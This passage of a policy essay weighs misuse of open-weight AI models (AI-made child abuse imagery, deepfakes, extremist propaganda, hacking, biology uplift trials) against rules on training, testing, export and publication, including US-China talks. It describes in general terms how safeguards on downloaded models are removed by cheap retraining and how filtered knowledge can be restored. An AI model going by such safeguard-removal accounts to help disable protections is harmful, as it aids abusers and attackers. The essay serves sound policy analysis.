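If the totals include the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. IWF placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos it saw.

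IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the growth in videos came in a year when many more open-source video models became available. It also notes that the count depends on where IWF's analysts look and what the public reports. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a change in searching, but that seems unlikely to explain an increase from 13 to 3,443.

IWF does not break its counts down by model, but it says that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders, who adapt the models and share the results. In December 2025 IWF's analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of known victims. One of these victims, whom IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders are sharing models trained on images of that abuse.

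Openness seems to matter more here than in the bank hacks. The IWF has seen offenders warn one another against using models that run on company servers, including xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try. Offenders worry that a company could keep their data and identify them, so they use open models even though these trail the commercial ones. Without models they could run privately, some would probably make less material or none, while others would use company models despite the risk.

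This evidence comes from particular dark-web communities that value anonymity highly. Offenders who use commercial services would have little reason to say so on a forum that bans the practice. The IWF has also found abuse imagery on ordinary chatbot websites, which suggests that some offenders choose convenience over secrecy.

Criminal cases can identify both the model and the user. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, to make thousands of abuse images. The investigation began because Instagram reported him for allegedly sending some of them to a 15-year-old boy on the platform. The police might never have learned about him if he had kept the images on his own computer.

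### Nude images of classmates and other people

The people who make fake nude images of someone they know are often teenagers, and many use a website or phone app that digitally undresses the person in a photograph. In one Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from the South Korean military and more than 200 of the country's schools and universities. More than 80 percent of those the police arrested were teenagers, according to the IWF.

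IWF does not identify the models behind these images, and the teenagers may not have known either. The app's operator runs the model, so users never have to download one. An operator with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards without permission, whereas one who rents a closed model risks losing access when the developer notices the misuse. Openness may therefore matter a lot to the operator even if it makes no difference to the teenager. However, a business that advertises to teenagers is easier to find than someone working alone at home.

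### Extremist material and attacks

Extremists have used AI for propaganda. In 2024, for example, supporters of Islamic State circulated videos in which AI-generated newsreaders presented the group's claims. A video usually doesn't reveal whether its makers used an open-weight model or paid for a commercial service. The harm is also hard to measure, because extremists made plenty of propaganda before they had AI and few viewers leave any sign of whether a video persuaded them.

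Investigators can learn more after an attack, when they have the attacker's devices. On January 1, 2025, a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. The police said he had asked ChatGPT, a closed model, about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. If so, he could probably have found it with a search engine, and using an open-weight model would have made little difference to the attack. It might have hindered the investigation, though, because the only record of his questions would have been on his own equipment.

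### Biological and chemical weapons

*Beyond the Binary* stated in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It also reported a broad consensus that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including help with creating new pathogens. To test that prediction without waiting for real attacks, researchers have run trials in which beginners attempt harmless versions of the relevant work.

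Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Each worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

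AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

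So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely but are consistent with a modest effect or none.

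Beginners did much better with AI in a trial of computer-based biology tasks that Scale Labs ran with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Scale Labs reports that beginners using AI consistently beat people who had only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. The models' refusals did not appear to hold them back much.

The two results are compatible. A model can answer a written question well, but someone in a laboratory also has to keep cells free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Beginners may also fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and the AI group ordered the right materials no more often than the internet group.

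Hong and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The results are still relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, where the measured lag is four to six months, then by early 2026 people could download models about as good as the ones in the trial.

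The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Some of the failures came from mistakes about DNA that better models would probably avoid, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of them. Users may also get better at asking for help. Manual skill will probably improve more slowly, unless models get much better at guiding people through physical work or automated laboratories do that work for them. I expect the benefit from AI to have grown since mid-2025, but neither trial shows by how much.

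Even a large benefit in a trial like this would not show that a beginner could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to do the work from start to finish. But people with some training might benefit more than these beginners did, because they can tell when the model is wrong. Neither trial covered chemical weapons.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. This is a sensible way to estimate how much risk one more release would add. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without anyone ever finding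 a release dangerous.

### What private use hides

A comparison of published cases will tend to exaggerate closed models' share of misuse, because private copies of open-weight models leave no company logs. Developers of closed models have logs and can publish the misuse they find, as Anthropic did with the extortion case.

Investigators usually need a mistake, a seized computer or an informant to discover that someone has misused a private copy. The bank hacker mistakenly left the files open. Without them, the police would have had mainly a list of internet addresses. Lee reports that the police had identified 28 addresses, most of which the hacker had used to hide the real source. Police often can't identify a suspect at all. Since 2024, South Korean financial companies have reported 18 hacks that appeared to come from abroad, and the attackers in 16 remain unidentified, according to The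 Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). When the police can't identify an attacker, they will rarely know which model the attacker used.

IWF has a similar problem, because much of the material it looks for is on offline devices or moves through encrypted networks. Its analysts also have to recognise which images are AI-generated. They rely partly on obvious mistakes, so they may count the most convincing fakes as photographs. As models improve, IWF could miss a growing share of AI-generated images even if it finds just as many files.

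Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. These numbers show how easy such models are to get, but not how many people use them to cause harm, since novelists and security researchers also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

Recorded cases probably understate the amount of misuse, although some of them were not misuse at all. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

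The absence of recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred when detection is unlikely. If ten groups had tried to get help with a weapon from a private copy of a model, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each attempt, there would still be a 35 percent chance that they discovered none. Successful attacks are easier to detect, because a bank notices stolen data and a city would notice an epidemic. The lack of any known mass-casualty attack involving an open-weight model is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has carried out a large one, but we can infer very little from it about how many people have tried or how far they got.

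## What rules on developers change before and after a release

Governments have the most influence over an open-weight model before anyone outside the developer has a copy. Until then they can limit how the developer trains the model, require tests, or forbid publication. Afterwards they can still punish the developer, but that won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Limits on training

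A dangerous model can't be published or stolen if nobody trains it. The strictest detailed proposal to limit training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers think superhuman AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications).

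That limit is low. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per token of text for each active parameter. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over three times the limit.

The ban would not affect models that are already public, but the draft's hardware rules might. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Running K3 on three servers with eight H100s each would exceed that limit, although newer chips with more memory might hold the model and stay within it. Someone running a small model on a gaming card would be far below the limit. That gap matters less to MIRI than it would to a police force, because the draft treaty is meant to stop superintelligence, not fraud.

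### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A less drastic rule could control what a model learns. Most safeguards work by training a finished model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a little more training can bring it out again. If developers leave the dangerous material out of the training data, removing the model's refusals should reveal much less.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small AI model to choose which of those to discard. This added less than one percent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did far worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology,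 but about as well on everything else the researchers measured.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as existing safeguards that developers add at the end of training did.

The result is impressive, but the retraining needs little computing power. For a model of that size, 300 million tokens would take roughly nine hours on one data-centre chip and cost less than $30 at $3 an hour. An attacker would mainly struggle to collect that much specialised text and judge which of it is right. The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. Someone who already has the right scientific papers, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around part of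 the protection.

Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models might have been better at inferring the missing information. But even their largest models were tiny compared with K3.

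Filtering training data suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. It suits hacking much less, since a model that understands code well enough to repair it can probably also find its flaws. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected during the later stages of training. If so, filtering the original training text would have missed much of that ability. Developers of image models can leave out abuse imagery, but offenders already make custom models by adding their own pictures. Filtering is therefore least effective against the misuse that investigators see most, and it works best against biological misuse, where there is the least evidence that private actors have used AI successfully.

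The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not to remove dangerous knowledge from it. A government that did require removal could check the result by training the finished model further and testing whether the dangerous knowledge returned, without reading trillions of words of training data.

### Tests before release

The AI Act requires testing, and it applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers. But under Article 53, "this exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks".

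The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. K3 would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on about 16 trillion tokens, little more than DeepSeek used for V3. The open-source exemption therefore exempts the models that worry governments most from very few duties.

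AI testing in the United States was still voluntary in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "everything has been voluntary by the companies", in an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would change this. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

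The bills differ in how early they would regulate developers. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might spot a problem during training. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would seem to cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network by mistake, but perhaps not a downloaded model that breaks in because a criminal told it to.

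A pre-release test is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. Testers have to predict what other people will manage to do with the model over several years. They should at least retrain it for harmful uses before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### The decision to publish

Testing by itself doesn't prevent a release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that allow more openness for models a risk assessment shows to be safer. Some developers already do this voluntarily. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgment that a recent Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", although Meta had been the best-known American publisher of weights.

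An American law requiring permission to publish model weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code. But nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them, unlike source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read.

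The US government has mostly used export law and has placed few restrictions on published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could download something better. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

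The Trump administration then used export law against a closed service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*.

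This episode shows how much power a government has over a closed model after its release. After one letter from the government, every customer in the world lost access to two models, and the government got additional safeguards before access returned. A letter could not have cut off access to K3 in this way. But the order restricted the kind of access that was already easiest to police.

China's planned rule is almost the opposite. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. Moving the technology itself abroad would count as an export, but using a Chinese model through an API, website or app would not. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report how the commerce ministry explained the plan to the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry was partly concerned that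 "non-state actors" or malicious organisations might get hold of technology for generating malicious code.

According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft's restricted category would include any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or is in the world's top ten on public rankings at the time of export. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have qualified. But new open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which Xie and Huang say would let the exporter go ahead more or less as soon as it has filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

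| Rule | Models it covers | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train such a model, so none can appear |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Same duties as for closed models |
| US export rule of January 2025 (abandoned) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Excluded |
| China's draft export list | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Automatic licence for new releases; earlier ones excluded |

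### After the release

The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective for closed models, but recalling an open-weight model would depend on everyone who downloaded it deleting their copies.

The Commission can also fine the developer up to three percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine can't undo a release, though it might make the developer more careful about the next one. It would probably deter Meta or Google more than a Chinese start-up with few customers or assets in Europe.

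The duty to report serious incidents also loses much of its value, since the developer of an open-weight model may learn of an incident only from the news.

The Act also does little about people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing the safeguards for a few thousand dollars uses far less than that. The Commission had good reasons for a high threshold, since a hospital that adapts a model to its records shouldn't have the same duties as the model's developer. But the person who makes a model more dangerous will often have no duties as a developer either, so governments have to rely on ordinary criminal law, or on rules for the companies that host models and rent out computers.

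### Developers outside the rule

These powers apply only to developers that a government can reach. A criminal needs only one good model and can choose from any published anywhere in the world, so a national rule affects that criminal only if it stops the best of them.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. If the United States had banned American developers from publishing weights that month, Amazon's Ergo would have left the market, but Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a better model, would have remained. The ban would have hurt American users somewhat while hindering criminals almost not at all. A Chinese ban would have done more, lengthening the release lag by about three months. A joint ban would have left only the models that were already public and those that developers in other countries could make. Old models would still have been useful to criminals, but less so each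 month as defenders got better tools.

The release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a developer outside the rules undoing another developer's restraint. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. EconoTimes reports that on one test of building complete exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent.

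So Anthropic's restriction kept this level of ability from the public for less than five months. The restriction still served some purpose, since Anthropic had given selected organisations early access so they could fix their software. It also seems that GLM-5.3 was generally less capable than those two tests suggest. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models on its combined benchmarks.

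Governments can put some pressure on foreign developers. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that the US Commerce Department had already placed Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List. The company still released GLM-5.3, which American officials judged the most capable open-weight model for hacking. This is good evidence that listing a company does not prevent it from publishing a model, though GLM-5.3 might have arrived sooner if Z.ai had been able to buy American chips freely.

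Chip controls work earlier, by making training slower and more expensive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep American companies in the lead, but adds that Chinese developers are finding ways around them. One way is to use chips in other countries over the internet. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about such remote access, which CNAS discusses in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*.

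Chip controls can delay a developer that refuses to cooperate, but they can't restrict what it publishes. A company that has spent months working around them may see a free, popular model as the best way to compete.

### Whether China will restrict open releases

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing certainly has the power to stop these releases, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk.

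They have several reasons to allow publication. Free models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and staff, and may win customers for Chinese cloud services. They also undercut American companies' prices. The Chinese companies are short of chips and have trouble serving every user while also training new models, so publishing the weights helps by letting other people supply the computers. Publishing models openly is also government policy. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

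Webster doubts that fear of what dissidents could do with an uncensored model will lead the Communist Party to crack down, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks and use platforms that the state watches closely. An uncensored model does not help much in getting around these controls.

Hacking seems a more likely reason for Beijing to change its mind, because a criminal can use a Chinese model against a Chinese bank as easily as against a South Korean one. Webster thinks it's entirely possible that this risk will change Beijing's mind, but thinks it had not done so by August. The tests available at the time had found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking. GLM-5.3's weights came out two weeks later.

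China's position has shown signs of change since then. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS analysis, treats the October draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

One part of the draft took effect immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for open releases within about a week, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The new requirement evidently did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, though the model is the same size as K3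 and well above the draft's threshold.

Under an automatic licence, officials get notice of a release but no routine chance to refuse it. Still, once companies are used to filing, the government could make approval harder to get without writing a new system. The draft would also ban the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at both would count. If so, the ban could apply to the successors of GLM-5.3. Otherwise, a developer could publish one of the world's best hacking tools under an automatic licence because the model also has other uses.

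A crackdown in China would slow the spread of new hacking tools more than any American law could, but it would also leave people elsewhere more dependent on a few closed American services. The Chinese government might also keep selling foreigners access to the same models through Chinese servers, where it could see what they asked.

### The US-China talks

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and the stated American purpose was to prevent this kind of spread. After President Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments, but it didn't mention that purpose. The US government had made no similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi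 Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Trump was less committed to guardrails than Bessent. In an interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, he said it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. Earlier talks between them, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement, although later that year their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

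Some Chinese experts shared the American worry about private attackers. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University cited the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors as a risk that crosses borders. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and other things as security matters. China could accept Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals and still reject limits on publishing weights.

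In May, Bessent expected the talks within four to eight weeks. But in late July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not settled who would attend or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, leaving chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

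The two presidents endorsed that idea in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting in November. Neither quoted passage mentions non-state actors or open-weight models. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

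The meeting had not yet taken place by November 17. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

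If Chinese testers found that a model about to be published could break into power stations, a warning through a working channel would still give American companies some time to prepare, but it would not stop the release. Six months after Bessent announced the aim, the talks had produced no public commitment to keep any model from anyone. The closest thing to one was China's draft export list, which gives the same reason, but Beijing wrote it without an agreement.

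### What restriction would cost

Most people who download open-weight models are not criminals, and a rule against publishing the models would take them away from these users too. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), argues that open weights widen access to AI, encourage competition and give people more control over technology they depend on. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers.

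Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has the opposite interest, but its chief executive also opposes a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, which they could do whether or not they published the weights. This is an argument against protectionist bans, but it doesn't settle what to do about open models that do have dangerous capabilities.

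Researchers would lose a lot from a broad ban, because studying how a model works internally, or whether its safeguards survive retraining, usually requires the weights. *Deep Ignorance* is an example of research on safeguards for open models. Governments could give approved researchers private access to restricted models, but this would favour well-known universities, and a scientist in a poorer country might never get approval. A narrow rule would do less damage, because much of this research uses small models that none of the thresholds would cover.

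The effect on competition is a harder problem. Without good open models, start-ups would have to buy from a few companies that may also compete with them. Testing duties would burden small developers more than Google, although few small developers can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

Tech Policy Press takes a middle position that seems sensible. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says this doesn't mean their developers should escape the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. For some models, however, the only effective way to reduce the risk may be to withhold the weights, so such a duty could in effect become a ban on the most capable open models.

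Smaller countries have the most to lose because they have few alternatives. According to Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and many can't afford to rely on expensive closed ones. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built national models based wholly or partly on those of the French developer Mistral. An older model may be good enough for translating official forms into Bulgarian, but not for a hospital or bank that has to defend itself against attackers using the newest one.

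Open weights don't make these countries fully independent either. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, observes that relying uncritically on Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. A country keeps the models it has downloaded, but it depends on others to publish new ones, and a policy change in Beijing or at Meta could end the supply without warning.

Some Americans would rather compete with Chinese open models than restrict them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, and the House committee also recommends building an American alternative. Such models could help companies and foreign governments that want a model they can trust. But they would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals will choose whichever model is most useful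 to them, and they can remove the safeguards from American models too.

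## How far mines and model weights compare, with a worked example

Armed groups that couldn't get factory-made mines built their own. Hardly any private actor could build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), but anyone can copy one once its developer has published the weights. The Ottawa Treaty's record therefore understates how well AI rules can work before a model's weights are released and overstates how well they can work afterward.

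### Mines and models side by side

The last column of the table gives the error in judging AI rules from the mine record alone. "Too weak" means the rules would look less effective than they are likely to be, and "too strong" means they would look more effective.

| | Antipersonnel mine | Open-weight model | How the mine record makes AI rules look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first unit | Low | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for the most capable | Too weak |
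| Cost of a copy | About the same as the first unit | Almost nothing | Too strong |
| Can a private actor make a substitute? | Yes, from shells or fertiliser | Not at first, but falling costs may allow it within years | Too weak, but less so each year |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, by finding and destroying each mine | No | Too strong |
| How fast it becomes obsolete | Hardly at all | In months or years, if defenders adapt | Too weak, except for harms with no defence |
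| How visible production is | Factories are visible, workshops are not | The largest training runs are visible, small ones are not | Too weak for the largest models, about right for small ones |

Before a developer publishes a model, the most important row is the cost of training, because it leaves governments with only a few developers to watch. After publication, the cost of copying matters more than any other row, since a shortage of detonators can limit how many mines an armed group lays, but no such shortage limits the number of copies of K3.

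Mines hardly become obsolete, because a human leg is as easy to injure as it was fifty years ago. A model that finds software flaws will still run on a criminal's computer years later, but it becomes less useful as companies fix the flaws it can find. Delaying criminals' access to the model therefore has a value that it doesn't have with mines. Some kinds of misuse are more like mines. An image model from 2024 can still make abuse imagery of a child, because this doesn't depend on a flaw that somebody could fix.

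The largest training runs are hard to hide. The biggest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), whereas a bomb-maker can work in a shed. In this respect, training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than making a mine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, "a physical bottleneck".

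Published weights are also easier to check than a rebel army's stores. Loke and Casper write in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard, without having to trust its developer. The investigators who visited the MILF did not have this advantage. But criminals can download published weights as soon as outsiders can inspect them.

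So many governments accepted the mine ban partly because they didn't need mines much, a factor the table leaves out. Erickson's *Changing History?* recounts how campaigners brought in retired military leaders to argue that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Even the large states that opposed the treaty did little to block it. Governments and investors value AI far more, so the Ottawa Treaty's wide membership is a poor guide to how many countries would accept strict limits on AI.

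### What it costs to train a model

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to put the cost of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of two- to threefold a year over the previous eight years, and projected that even at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

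Those figures cover only the final run that produces the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Moonshot's chief executive gave the same reason for disowning the widely reported $4.6 million figure for an earlier Kimi model. Yicai's *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* quotes him as saying "a major part is research and experiments".

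Developers of open-weight models spend much less than OpenAI. Over a year, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that Z.ai's final training run cost roughly $27 million and MiniMax's roughly $32 million. So a company can supply the world with a capable model on a small fraction of a leading developer's budget, but that is still far more than nearly any criminal could pay.

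### How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The cost of training the most expensive model rises each year, but the cost of matching an older model falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. They say greater efficiency has an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets those with large budgets reach a higher one. Large developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else gets it later.

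The computation needed to train a language model to a given capability falls each year, but the rate is very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold by tracking the least computation that any model has needed to match an existing capability.

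These rates measure computation, and chips are also getting cheaper. If the computation needed falls threefold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more of it, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost falls about 4.5-fold each year.

The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and partly because few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found that capability at a fixed amount of training computation improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale.

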